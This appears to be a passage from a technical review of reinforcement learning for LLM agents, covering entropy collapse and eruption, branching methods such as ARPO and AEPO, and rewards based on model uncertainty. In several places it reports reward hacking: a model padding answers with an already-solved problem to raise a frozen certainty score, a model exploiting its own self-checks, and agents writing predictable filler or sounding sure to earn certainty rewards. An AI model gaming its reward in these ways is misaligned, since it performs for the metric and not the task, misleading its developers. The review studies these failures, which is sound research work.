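The early studies relied heavily on Qwen models, whose pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) included a lot of mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, using few examples, incorrect labels or rewards from the model itself. Qwen models learned from these weak signals in mathematics and science but failed on the graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. Llama models failed in all three subjects.

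In tests that supplied right answers for only eight mathematics problems, a Llama model reached nearly its highest training reward by step 55 and gained 10.8 points on MATH500. A Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. This difference supports He and colleagues' view that a model's existing knowledge matters. Rahman and colleagues interpret the Llama model's rapid rise as memorisation. He and colleagues also saw rapid agreement on 32 problems, but considered it harmless because the Qwen model's other abilities survived. A small training set may prevent collapse without teaching a weaker model much.

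Models were more likely to learn when the steps of their solutions supported their answers. Output diversity did not predict learning, as the Llama models produced more varied outputs than the Qwen models throughout training but generalised worse. Rahman and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on more mathematical text and then on written-out reasoning, after which it learned from all three kinds of weak signal. Training it on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

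### Checks outside the model

Intuitor shows why freezing the scorer is not enough when the reward is certainty. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a fixed copy of the original model. Around step 100, the trained model began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers. The familiar text raised the score, and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen in their run with a scorer that changed with the model. The frozen scorers in the previous section measured belief in a known answer, so an agent has much less to gain from adding irrelevant, easily predicted text.

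He et al. argue that longer training needs a check that does not depend on the model's confidence. They prefer tasks whose solutions are much easier to check than to find, for example by running a program against tests or using a proof checker. They tried a weaker version of this on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own solutions by following written instructions to check each number and the result.

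This worked much better than rewarding the average log-probability. Agreement between the model's judgements and the true results fell around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, but then recovered and stayed above 0.5. The share of correct solutions kept rising during this time. A version of the model that was better at following instructions rose from above 60% accuracy to above 80%. The base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, so the quality of the check still depended on the model.

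Search agents can rarely check an answer so easily. Confirming that Empire Distribution is based in San Francisco takes much the same search as finding it out, which is why the methods in earlier sections use reference answers. Even with a known answer and an outcome reward, ΔBelief-RL collapsed when its belief reward was weighted too heavily.

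## How entropy rises and falls while agents are trained

An agent's policy entropy changes during training even when the agent is rewarded only for completing its task. It may fall steadily, swing up and down, or surge until training breaks down. We can therefore attribute a change in entropy to an uncertainty reward only if we know how entropy would have changed without it.

In all these cases, entropy falls when training adds probability to outputs that were already likely, and rises when training takes probability away from them. Suppose an agent writes one query 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.33 nats. If training moves the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, entropy falls to 0.06. If it moves them to 0.7 and 0.3, entropy rises to 0.61. The rises are harder to explain than the falls, because most of an agent's successes come from things it was already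 likely to do, so we would expect successful training to lower entropy.

### Descent while the agent learns the format

Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, used GRPO and GiGPO to train Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and search questions, and tracked policy entropy throughout. Entropy fell at first, while the share of attempts with valid tool calls and actions rose sharply and then levelled off.

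Their explanation is that an attempt succeeds only if its format and content are both right, and a new agent usually gets the format wrong. Suppose 20% of attempts have a valid format, 60% have the right content, and the two are independent, so 12% succeed. Raising the share with a valid format by 10 points increases the success rate by 6 points, while raising the share with the right content by 10 points increases it by only 2. Training therefore mainly improves the format, moving probability from many kinds of malformed text to a few valid ones.

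Results from the Llama models support this account. These models could not produce valid attempts at first, so Li and colleagues trained them on example transcripts before the household and shopping tasks. After this training, the descent was much shorter or nearly disappeared.

### Why wrong attempts can weaken right ones

After the decline, entropy rose sharply, fell gradually and rose again. Li and colleagues call this "cyclical entropy eruption". The reward often stalled or fell during the eruptions.

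An update that makes a wrong attempt less likely can also make a right one less likely. One proposed explanation is that the two are too similar. For example, two attempts to buy a lamp may use the same search and nearly the same sentences, and differ only in the option the agent clicks at the end. The model represents them internally in almost the same way, so lowering the probability of the wrong attempt also lowers that of the right one.

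For each attempt j, let gⱼ be its gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that attempt more likely. Let cⱼ be the average overlap (the dot product) between gⱼ and the gradients of all the attempts in the group. A small update then changes the group's average log-probability in proportion to

Σ Aⱼ cⱼ

where Aⱼ is the advantage. In an invented group, two right attempts have advantages of +1 and overlaps of 0.4, and two wrong ones have advantages of −1 and overlaps of 0.9. The sum is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0, so the attempts become less likely on average. If they were the model's most likely outputs, entropy rises.

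Wrong attempts can have larger overlaps because unlikely tokens produce larger gradients, as in the analysis behind EMPG. A wrong attempt with a few unlikely tokens can therefore change the model more than a right attempt made of likely ones.

The timing of an entropy eruption in a WebShop run fits this explanation. Just before it, attempts with negative advantages overlapped more with the rest of their group than attempts with positive advantages did, and afterwards this pattern had largely disappeared. Li and colleagues also report that the average log-probability of correct attempts fell during training, but this is weaker evidence because they averaged over different attempts at each step. The average log-probability of a model's own samples is roughly its negative entropy, so the fall may mostly reflect the same rise in entropy.

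*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a 3-billion-parameter search agent at several points in its training. The team applied a single GRPO update for one question at a time and compared the log-probability of the same correct attempts before and after. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made the correct attempts less likely for more than half of the questions.

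They also found that by step 140, about 60% of wrong attempts began with a search that returned the same documents as the search in a correct attempt. GRPO penalises such a search along with the rest of the wrong attempt, as it did with the good first search in the *Rap Game* transcript. In these runs, entropy rose slowly, then surged, and training collapsed.

Li and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why entropy falls again. When entropy is high, attempts differ more and interfere less with each other, so training can again strengthen the correct ones. As the policy narrows, its attempts become more alike and the next entropy eruption begins.

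They say this cycle distinguishes agents from models trained on single-turn reasoning such as mathematics, where entropy usually falls and stays low. But they compared the similarity of agent attempts only with that of answers to general instructions. Solutions to the same mathematics problem may also be very similar, so it is unclear whether similarity explains the difference.

### Repeated sentences, invented attributes and SEAL

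During eruptions, the agents also wrote worse text. At several points in training, Li and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts and measured the share of sentences repeated within the same response. On WebShop, they also measured how often the agent selected product attributes that were not on the page. Both rates rose during eruptions, with both algorithms and across several models.

Some of this damage persisted after the eruption. An attempt full of repeated sentences can still end with the right purchase and earn the full reward. Training then reinforces the repetition, and as entropy falls, the policy may come to produce mostly attempts that contain it. The worst case was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WebShop, whose reward dropped to zero after an eruption and whose final success rate was 0%.

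Their remedy is SEAL (separation-enhanced agent learning). During training, a small classifier uses the model's internal representation of each token to predict whether the token comes from a right or a wrong attempt. Including the classifier's error, multiplied by a weight, in the training objective pushes the model to represent right and wrong attempts differently. The agent does not need the classifier after training.

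SEAL raised average success in all 16 single-run comparisons on ALFWorld and WebShop, and it brought the failed Llama run up to 79.7%. Entropy swung less, and the agents repeated fewer sentences. Li and colleagues repeated four of the comparisons with three random seeds (success rates in per cent):

| Model and task | GRPO | GRPO + SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, ALFWorld | 91.3 ± 2.4 | 94.2 ± 2.6 |
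| Llama 3.2 3B, WebShop | 67.1 ± 4.1 | 77.0 ± 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ALFWorld | 82.2 ± 2.6 | 83.4 ± 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WebShop | 77.0 ± 1.8 | 77.7 ± 1.2 |

The gain for Llama on WebShop is convincing. For Qwen, Li and colleagues highlight single-run gains of 2.8 and 3.1 points, which shrink to 1.2 and 0.8 over three runs. On search questions, the gains were 4.0 points for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen, each from a single run.

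SEAL can only help after attempts diverge. If a right and a wrong attempt begin with the same query, the model represents that query identically in both, so no classifier can tell them apart. Deng and colleagues act on the probabilities directly, by penalising an update when it makes an action less likely. Compared with ordinary GRPO, which collapses in this setting, their method raised average scores by 45% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

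### Swings in attempts of more than 30 turns

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *EPO* that entropy collapse is not the main problem in training agents over many turns. On ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, where an attempt can take more than 30 turns and is rewarded only at the end, they saw entropy swing widely under PPO while the reward stagnated.

Their method, entropy-regularized policy optimization, combines an entropy bonus with a penalty for leaving a corridor. The program keeps a running average of entropy over all past training steps and penalises tokens whose entropy is too far above or below it. The table shows average success rates in per cent on familiar kinds of task, without and with EPO:

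| Algorithm | ScienceWorld (7B) | ALFWorld (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 38.4 → 96.8 | 72.3 → 73.4 |
| GRPO | 81.6 → 83.8 | 63.3 → 75.8 |

The 152% improvement in the abstract is the first entry, where the run was going badly without EPO. GRPO without EPO already did more than twice as well as PPO on the same task. The corridor seems to matter, because the bonus without it levelled off at a success rate of 50 to 60% on ScienceWorld. With the corridor, the agent solved nearly every task, but its entropy still ended up low, falling from 1.2 to 0.3.

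Xu and colleagues attribute the swings to the use of the same parameters for every turn, which they say prevents training from encouraging variety in early turns without affecting late ones. They tested this by giving early turns a larger entropy bonus than late turns. They report in the introduction that the entropy curves hardly changed for either set of turns, but in a later section that entropy in the late turns dropped too quickly. If the second description is right, the bonus can affect some turns more than others, and the swings need a further explanation.

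### Reasoning before acting

Most of the tokens an agent writes are reasoning, and only a few name an action. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, therefore measured the entropy of the action tokens alone. This entropy was generally lower when the agent reasoned first than when it acted directly on the observation. They call this exploration contraction and argue that it makes training settle too early.

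Removing the reasoning roughly halved the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on ALFWorld examples, from 39.7% to 19.9%. Under reinforcement learning, it helped in all eight comparisons with GRPO and DAPO, but in only one of four with PPO. Zhang and Zhang wanted to keep the reasoning, so their method, ActRe, has the agent act first and justify the action afterwards in an early stage of training, then restores the usual order. Success rates in per cent were:

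| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with reasoning | 72.8 | 77.6 | 60.1 | 66.1 |
| GRPO without reasoning | 83.6 | 86.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| ActRe | 83 | 86 | 64 | 69 |

ActRe clearly beats GRPO with reasoning, but overall it does no better than GRPO without reasoning. Its advantage over the latter is that the final agent still explains its actions.

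An agent's attempts can differ even when its action entropy after reasoning is low. Suppose an agent's reasoning leads it to choose the kitchen in half its attempts and the bedroom in the other half. If the action is certain once the reasoning is written, the action entropy at that point is zero in every attempt. Zhang and Zhang argue that different lines of reasoning often end in the same action. Counting the distinct actions across attempts would test this claim, but measuring the entropy after reasoning cannot.

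### A search agent whose entropy fell by nearly two thirds

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter search agent whose first version showed the entropy collapse that Xu and colleagues play down. In the training logs, its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Verma reports that the attempts in each group became similar and earned similar rewards, so the agent stopped learning, although nothing crashed and the reward could still look healthy.

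Verma then tried a constant entropy bonus in two versions of the agent. Entropy still collapsed when the bonus was small, and when it was large, entropy rose so much that the agent's text became incoherent. The fourth version relaxed GRPO's limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability. This let rare tokens gain probability faster, but it only delayed the collapse.

The fifth version used Clip-Cov, which blocks the update on a tiny fraction of tokens, those that are both unusually likely and unusually well rewarded. Reinforcing such tokens is what lowers entropy. Entropy oscillated and then declined gently from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750. That is more than three times the first version's starting entropy, so the two runs must have differed in other ways besides whether entropy fell.

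Between steps 500 and 750, while entropy was still declining, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on one question set and 5.6 on another. Each set had only about 36 questions, so the gains were three more correct answers on the first and two on the second, which is weak evidence that a gentle fall in entropy does no harm.

### Why the results differ

Entropy can also rise without apparent problems. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu et al., 2026) trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters with GRPO on tasks built from nearly 2,000 tool environments, and both reward and entropy grew steadily. Policy entropy measures diversity across attempts only indirectly, since an agent can vary its wording while making the same queries. The table compares the studies and the kind of exploration each one measured.

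| Study | Tasks and algorithm | Entropy | Exploration measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Household, shopping, search; GRPO, GiGPO | Falls, then erupts and subsides repeatedly | Diversity, indirectly |
| Deng and colleagues | Search; GRPO | Rises slowly, then surges | Diversity, indirectly; information-seeking, through the documents found by the first search |
| Xu and colleagues | Science, household; PPO, GRPO | Swings widely under PPO | Diversity, indirectly |
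| Zhang and Zhang | Household, shopping; mainly GRPO | Lower for actions after reasoning | Diversity of the next action |
| Verma | Search; GRPO variants | Falls in the first version | Diversity, indirectly; information-seeking, through the number of turns |
| Dong and colleagues | Many tool environments; GRPO | Rises steadily | Diversity, indirectly |

The algorithm alone cannot explain the differences. Deng and colleagues describe PPO as fairly stable and GRPO as prone to collapse, while Xu and colleagues found PPO unstable and GRPO much steadier. The number of turns may explain why their findings differ. PPO's second network must predict the final reward, which is presumably harder at the start of a 30-turn experiment than after one or two searches. GRPO does not need this prediction, but it is vulnerable when right and wrong attempts share a good first search.

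The starting point and the variety of tasks may matter too. Dong and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on 40,000 example attempts, so the models had probably learned the format before reinforcement learning began. The thousands of unfamiliar tools may also keep attempts too different to interfere much with each other. Dong and colleagues relaxed the same limit as Verma's fourth version, too. However, their published curves are smoothed, which could hide short spikes.

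Verma's finding that entropy fell is the hardest to reconcile with the other results, because Deng and colleagues trained a similar kind of agent and saw entropy surge within 140 steps. Verma trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited the interference, but nobody has tested this.

### Entropy as a diagnostic

A fall in entropy can mean that an agent has learned its task or that it has stopped trying alternatives. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that work with text and images, counts a fall as a collapse only if it lasts and the reward has stopped improving. After a collapse, training restarts from an earlier checkpoint with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. A collapsed agent may keep making many tool calls that repeat nearly the same search, so the number of calls doesn't reveal the collapse.

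Steady entropy can be misleading as well. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe agents whose reasoning varies from attempt to attempt but hardly depends on the task. An agent might have twenty ways of writing that it will consider the options carefully, and use them for every question. The total variety of its reasoning Z over tasks X splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

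The first term is the mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning depends on the task. The second is the variety within one task, which ordinary entropy measures approximate. To estimate the mutual information, the program computes how probable a piece of reasoning would be under each task in the batch. If the reasoning is generic, it is about as probable under the other tasks as under its own, so with 64 tasks the program identifies the right one only 1.6% of the time.

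A version of this measure had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Neither predicts performance well, but entropy hardly predicts it at all. Wang and colleagues add that an entropy bonus can make the problem worse. When all the attempts at a task earn similar rewards, the reward gives little direction, and the bonus keeps encouraging variety whether or not that variety is relevant to the task.

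Verma found an earlier warning sign in several failed runs, where the number of turns per attempt jumped about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma also warns against comparing entropy levels across tasks, because healthy runs in one group of experiments had entropy near 0.8, while the best method in another reached 3.84.

### Consequences for uncertainty rewards

None of these studies added an uncertainty reward, so their implications for such rewards have to be inferred. Early in training, attempts with valid tool calls probably have lower entropy than attempts with malformed ones, so a reward for low entropy would favour them even if the agent had found nothing out. This may be harmless, since developers want valid tool calls anyway, but a rise in the reward at this stage would be poor evidence of better information-seeking. TEPO largely avoids the problem because it starts from models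 that have already learned to use tools.

During an eruption, the reward for the same tool call may change. Deng and colleagues measured an agent's certainty by the probability of the tokens it wrote, which normally moves in the opposite direction to entropy. At first, the agent was more certain when writing its first query than when writing after the result. Its certainty then fell in both places, but faster in the query, and from about step 110 it was less certain in the query than after the result. A reward like TEPO's, which checks whether entropy is lower after a call than before it, would therefore tend to count these searches as unhelpful before the reversal and helpful afterwards, even though the agent's certainty after reading the results had also fallen.

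Repeated sentences are a further risk. A reward for low average entropy already favours predictable filler, and eruptions make this fault common.

Rewarding certainty might also cause eruptions in entropy. A more certain agent produces more similar attempts, and Li and colleagues attribute the interference to this similarity. This applies when training also penalises wrong answers. When certainty was the only reward, as in one-shot entropy minimisation, entropy kept falling even after accuracy had peaked.

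EMPG's training stayed stable where DAPO's became erratic, which seems to be evidence against this worry. But the stability may come entirely from how EMPG rescales updates, not from its bonus for certainty. EMPG shrinks the updates on uncertain steps, including the updates from failed attempts that should interfere most with correct ones.

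## Methods that explore where the agent is uncertain

EMPG makes an agent learn less from the steps where it is uncertain. Other methods treat those steps as the best places to explore. Most of them change only where the program samples extra attempts, how large the updates are, or how long the agent writes, so in principle they can be combined with a reward for lower uncertainty. SELAUR is an exception because it rewards high uncertainty, though only in failed attempts.

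### Branching after a tool result

*Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao et al., 2025) measured the token entropy of two agents, one with a search engine and one with a Python interpreter. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result, and it rose more after search results than after Python output. Average entropy over all the reasoning that follows a tool result can still fall, as it mostly did after useful calls in TEPO's pilot.

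Their method, ARPO, spends part of its sampling budget at these points. In the best setting, 8 of the 16 attempts at a question start from the beginning. After each tool result, the program lets the model write a few tokens, compares their entropy with that of the attempt's first tokens, and computes

P = α + β · ΔH

Here ΔH is the normalised change in entropy, α is a base value and β is the weight given to entropy. If P exceeds a threshold, the program copies the attempt so far and continues it in several ways. With invented values of α = 0.3, β = 0.4 and a threshold of 0.4, a search with ΔH = 0.5 gives P = 0.5, so the attempt branches. A search with ΔH = −0.2 gives P = 0.22, so the attempt continues alone. (The paper divides the entropy change by the size of the vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens this would make ΔH far too small to matter, so the code presumably uses another scale.)

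Branching also helps with credit assignment. If an attempt makes one search and then splits into four, each branch gets its own advantage and the shared search gets the average of the four. Training therefore reinforces a search that usually leads to success, even if one branch fails. Because the branches start from the same state, comparing them comes close to the ideal of going back to that state and trying a different action.

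The table shows accuracy in per cent for ARPO and for its successor AEPO:

| Model and test | GRPO | ARPO | AEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ten reasoning benchmarks | 56.5 | 58.3 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ten reasoning benchmarks | 51.1 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, GAIA | 32.0 | 38.8 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, GAIA | 36.9 | 43.7 | 47.6 |

The GAIA scores imply a test set of 103 questions, so ARPO answered seven more correctly than GRPO with each model. ARPO also made about half as many tool calls as GRPO during training, presumably in part because branches reuse search results from before they split. But once trained, the ARPO agent made more than twice as many calls per question as the GRPO agent in TEPO's deep search tests.

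Dong and colleagues found that accuracy was highest with an entropy weight of 0.4 and lower with a weight of 1.0. Accuracy also fell a lot when all 16 attempts started from the beginning, which is good evidence that the branching itself helps.

### When the branches pile up

In *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Bao and colleagues, October 2025), many of the same researchers reported a flaw in ARPO. They found that 56.5% of high-entropy tool calls came in unbroken runs, some six calls long. An attempt that hit such a run kept branching and used up the budget, so 93.4% of the branches fell on only one to three attempts.

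Their method, AEPO, makes each further branching in a run less likely:

P = (α + γ · ΔH) · (1 − 0.2 · l)

Here l is the number of high-entropy branchings immediately before this one, and γ is the weight given to entropy. Suppose the first factor stays at 0.5 and the threshold is 0.35. P is then 0.5 at the first uncertain call, 0.4 at the second and 0.3 at the third, so the attempt branches twice and then continues without branching, which leaves the rest of the budget for other attempts.

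AEPO also makes one trial attempt to decide how many attempts should start from the beginning. It starts more of them there if the model is more uncertain after reading the question than after reading tool results. With the published settings, this adjustment has little effect, since a gap of one nat raises the number only from 8 to about 9.

With the 14-billion-parameter model, AEPO's pass@5 on GAIA was 65.0%, compared with 61.2% for ARPO, a difference of four questions. Dong and colleagues also grouped about 7,600 training attempts by similarity and found 62 clusters with AEPO and 54 with ARPO. This is limited evidence of diversity, because the attempts covered 640 different problems and the clusters may partly reflect their topics. Counting different approaches to the same problem would be a better test.

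Branching also reduces diversity. With 8 independent starts, there are at most 8 different first queries instead of 16, and every branch that follows a bad query inherits its results.

### Is an uncertain state worth exploring?

An agent's entropy can rise because a search opened up several promising directions or because the results were confusing. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGHT*, argue that ARPO's rule cannot distinguish these cases and wastes branches on confusing results. Their program branches when a result makes the right answer much more probable, measured by the change in its log-probability. When a result barely helps, the program adds a hint to work out what is missing and write a new query. Zhang and colleagues criticize entropy-based branching on similar grounds in their paper on IGRPO. Their method also favors attempts that have made the right answer more probable.

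*Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) argues instead that branching where the agent is already confident produces near-duplicates, so it branches at the steps with the highest entropy, at least 64 tokens apart. Near-duplicates are a problem for SIGHT, since an agent that has just found the decisive document will probably answer the same way in every branch. Zhong and colleagues deal with this by giving the agent a hint in the new branch to answer directly or consider another aspect of the question. They hide the hints when they update the model, so that it learns to act without them.

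A branching point is useful when different continuations lead to different outcomes. Neither entropy nor the probability of the right answer measures this directly. High entropy may only mean that the model could begin its next sentence in several ways, and a high probability of the right answer may mean that every branch will succeed. The entropy rule is practical because it can be used without knowing the right answer.

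### Larger updates on uncertain tokens

AEPO also changes how much the agent learns from each token. It multiplies a token's advantage by

1 + a · z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the token's entropy exceeds the average, and a is 0.2. A token two standard deviations above the average gets an advantage of +1.4 instead of +1 in a successful attempt, and −1.4 instead of −1 in a failed one. EMPG does the reverse and gives uncertain steps less weight. The two rules could still operate together, because EMPG weights whole steps and a step with low average entropy can contain a few very uncertain tokens.

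Larger updates on uncertain tokens make the agent learn faster at these points, but they don't reward it for being uncertain, and they may well make it certain faster too. If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, their entropy is as high as it can be, so reinforcing or penalising any one of them lowers it.

*Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Yan and colleagues, June 2026) introduces TAO-RL, which applies the multiplier only to tokens that follow a tool result, and only to the 20% of those with the highest entropy. TAO-RL also discards from the training data wrong attempts in which every tool call failed, and groups of attempts that were all right or all wrong.

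The tests used mathematics problems and gave the model a Python interpreter. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without either part of the method answered an average of 20.7% of problems correctly across six benchmarks. Discarding the unhelpful data raised this to 41.6%, and adding the multiplier raised it to 45.4%. Average pass@16 also rose, from 47.2% to 66.7% and then to 71.6%.

Discarding data therefore accounts for about five sixths of the gain in accuracy. The remaining 3.9 points still seem a lot for the multiplier, because a is only 0.01 in TAO-RL, so a token three standard deviations above the average gets an update only 3% larger. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of those 3.9 points. When Cao and colleagues set a to 0.1, accuracy fell substantially.

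AEPO averaged 28.1% in the same setup, and its accuracy declined late in training. Cao and colleagues attribute this to AEPO's use of unfiltered attempts and its entropy weighting of every token. Because AEPO ran without their filter, the comparison is better evidence about the filter than about where the weighting should apply.

### A reward for uncertain failures

*SELAUR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) makes the model's uncertainty part of the reward. It scores each token by combining its entropy, one minus the probability of the most likely token, and how close the two most likely tokens are in probability. It then averages these scores over each step. A successful attempt receives its ordinary reward. In a failed attempt, each step receives 0.95 times its normalised uncertainty, and the whole attempt receives a weighted average across steps, with later steps counting more.

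The idea is that a failure in which the agent hesitated is closer to a useful discovery than one in which it confidently repeated the same mistake. But this means training can reinforce an uncertain failure. For example, suppose a group has one success, which earns 1, and three failures, which earn 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so training makes the most uncertain failure more likely. If all four attempts fail, which ones training reinforces depends only on how uncertain the agent was. Rewards for certainty have the opposite problem, in which the agent learns only to sound sure.

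SELAUR builds on GiGPO. It raised success on WebShop from 67.6% to 76.6% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 79.3% to 79.7% with a 7-billion-parameter model.

The most relevant experiment replaced SELAUR's reward with alternatives while keeping the rest of the setup. In one of them, a success earned more if the agent had been certain, because the program multiplied its reward by exp(−uncertainty), and a failure earned nothing. In another, failures earned negative rewards, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a penalty for uncertain or ineffective actions. Success rates in per cent were:

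| Reward | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, no uncertainty | 88.3 | 67.6 |
| More for uncertain failures (SELAUR) | 89.1 | 76.6 |
| More for certain successes | 87.5 | 70.3 |
| Negative rewards for failures | 85.2 | 75.4 |

This is the closest to a fair comparison between rewarding uncertainty and rewarding certainty, and rewarding uncertainty did better, though not very convincingly. The ALFWorld scores are all multiples of 1/128, and if there were 128 test tasks, the agent trained with SELAUR solved two more than the agent rewarded for certainty. On WebShop its lead was larger, at 6.3 points, but negative rewards for failures did almost as well as SELAUR. The benefit on WebShop may come more from distinguishing between failures at all than from favouring the uncertain ones.

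The two rewards also apply to different attempts, so they are not true opposites. A designer could use both, which would push the agent to be certain when it succeeds and uncertain when it fails, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

### Stopping when uncertainty no longer changes

In *T²PO* (May 2026), Wang, Cui and colleagues present a method that acts while the agent is still working. They blame unstable training on what they call hesitation, in which an agent writes long reasoning that adds nothing or keeps repeating nearly the same turn. They combine entropy and a measure of confidence into a single number, M, and track how it changes.

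Within a turn, the program averages the size of the change in M over the latest tokens. If this average falls below a threshold, the program ends the reasoning and makes the agent write its action. Between turns, the program compares the average of M over the whole turn with that of the previous turn. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold (for example, 0.40 and 0.41 with a threshold of 0.02), it discards the new turn and has the agent try again, up to a fixed number of times.

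The rule measures the size of the change but not its direction. Turns at 0.55 and 0.25 would both pass, so an agent that becomes more confused counts as making progress as much as one that becomes surer. This protects searches that refute the agent's favourite answer. But steady uncertainty does not always mean wasted effort. An agent that opens one cupboard after another may be equally sure of each action and still see something new every time.

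With a 4-billion-parameter model and three random seeds, T²PO succeeded in 81.6% of WebShop tasks and 90.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 73.8% and 80.5% for GiGPO. It also needed about 25% fewer turns. Without the rule for repeated turns, its WebShop success fell to 63.7%, ten points below GiGPO, which neither ends reasoning early nor retries repeated turns. Ending reasoning early may therefore do harm unless the agent can also retry its turns. With a fixed limit on the length of reasoning, success was 79.2%, so much of the gain in success may not require measuring uncertainty. However, the average task score was clearly lower (85.0 against 93.8).

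### Penalising observations that bring nothing new

Dupty, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, need no model probabilities. Their program keeps a list of everything the agent has observed in an attempt. If a new observation has exactly the same text as an earlier one, the agent loses 1/40 of the reward for success. Over a whole attempt, the penalty is

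(number of observations − number of distinct observations) / 40

An agent that makes 50 observations, 20 of them distinct, loses 75% of the success reward, while one that makes 20 observations, 18 of them distinct, loses 5%. In ALFWorld, every impossible action gets the same reply, so the agent loses reward for each impossible action after the first.

An agent can avoid this penalty only by changing what it observes, not by writing more confidently. But new text may not be useful. The page about the wrong programme in the *Rap Game* attempt would count as new, and a web page that shows the time would look new on every visit. Dupty and colleagues suggest comparing meanings instead of exact text where observations vary like this.

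They ran a controlled test with two 1.5-billion-parameter agents that differed only in the penalty. After 100 training steps, they tested both on 128 ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated observations | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Information-gathering actions that revealed something new | 40.4% | 67.1% |
| Distinct places visited | 4.87 | 6.88 |
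| Target object found | 64.8% | 85.9% |

This is direct evidence about information-seeking within an attempt, which most of the other studies infer from accuracy or entropy. The agent with the penalty also completed more tasks. After longer training, it completed 94.5% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 82.8% for a retrained GiGPO agent.

On WebShop, the agent succeeded in 78.3% of tasks, compared with a published 65.0% for GiGPO, but repeated steps fell only from 43.3% to 40.8%. Such a small drop can hardly explain a gain of 13 points, so the training setups probably differed in other ways that affected the success rate.

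### Combining exploration with rewards for certainty

The methods differ in what high uncertainty changes during training:

| Method | What it controls | Effect of high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| ARPO, AEPO | Where attempts branch | More continuations |
| AEPO, TAO-RL | Size of the update on a token | Larger |
| EMPG, rescaling | Size of the update on a step | Smaller |
| EMPG, bonus | Reward for the previous step | Lower |
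| TEPO | Reward for a tool call | Lower if uncertainty rose after the call |
| SELAUR | Reward for a failed attempt | Higher |
| T²PO | Which text and turns to keep | None, as only changes matter |
| Penalty for repeats | Reward for an observation | None |

If a search refutes the agent's favourite answer and raises its entropy, ARPO would sample several continuations from that point, while TEPO's dense reward would give the search no bonus. These decisions are compatible, because branching determines what the program samples and the reward determines what it reinforces. Extra branches could make an uncertainty reward more informative by showing which continuations from the same state resolve the uncertainty.

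Over a long training run, however, the reward could gradually stop ARPO from branching. If training lowers entropy after tool results, fewer results reach ARPO's threshold. ARPO then uses the rest of its budget on ordinary attempts from the beginning, which makes it more like GRPO. *Branching Policy Optimization* would avoid this because it branches at the most uncertain steps of each attempt, and some steps always rank highest.

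T²PO and the penalty for repeats seem to combine well with a certainty reward, because they address two ways an agent could exploit it. T²PO would tend to cut short the predictable filler that lowers average entropy, and the penalty would take away reward when an agent repeats a predictable action to earn EMPG's bonus.

Rewarding both high and low entropy at the same step cannot work. A bonus of 0.1 per nat of entropy and a penalty of 0.1 per nat cancel out, and if the weights differ, only a weaker version of the larger one remains. The two rewards are compatible only if they apply to different things. For example, a designer could reward varied queries before a search and a clear conclusion after it.

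No published experiment seems to combine entropy-based branching with a reward for lower entropy. IGRPO comes closest, because it uses the probability of the right answer both to choose branches and to reward abandoned attempts. But both uses favour certainty about the right answer, so IGRPO does not test whether seeking uncertainty and reducing it work well together.

Direct comparisons are almost as rare, and their results conflict. SELAUR's reward for uncertain failures beat its reward for certain successes. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, TEPO's dense reward scored an average of 4.5 points higher than ARPO and AEPO, mainly because of its results on 60 competition problems. Neither comparison included pass@k or a count of distinct queries, so they don't show which approach makes agents explore more.

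## When lower uncertainty means confident error

An agent's entropy falls when the agent reads good evidence, but also when it reads a false page that is clearly written, or when training has taught it to write confidently. A reward based on entropy alone increases in all three cases.

### A false page and a true one

In an invented attempt, an agent has to find the city where a band started. Before searching, it gives the right city a probability of 0.40, a wrong city 0.40 and a third city 0.20. Its first search returns a fan site that plainly names the wrong city. Its second returns an interview in which the founders name the right one. The agent cannot reconcile the two pages and ends up torn between two cities:

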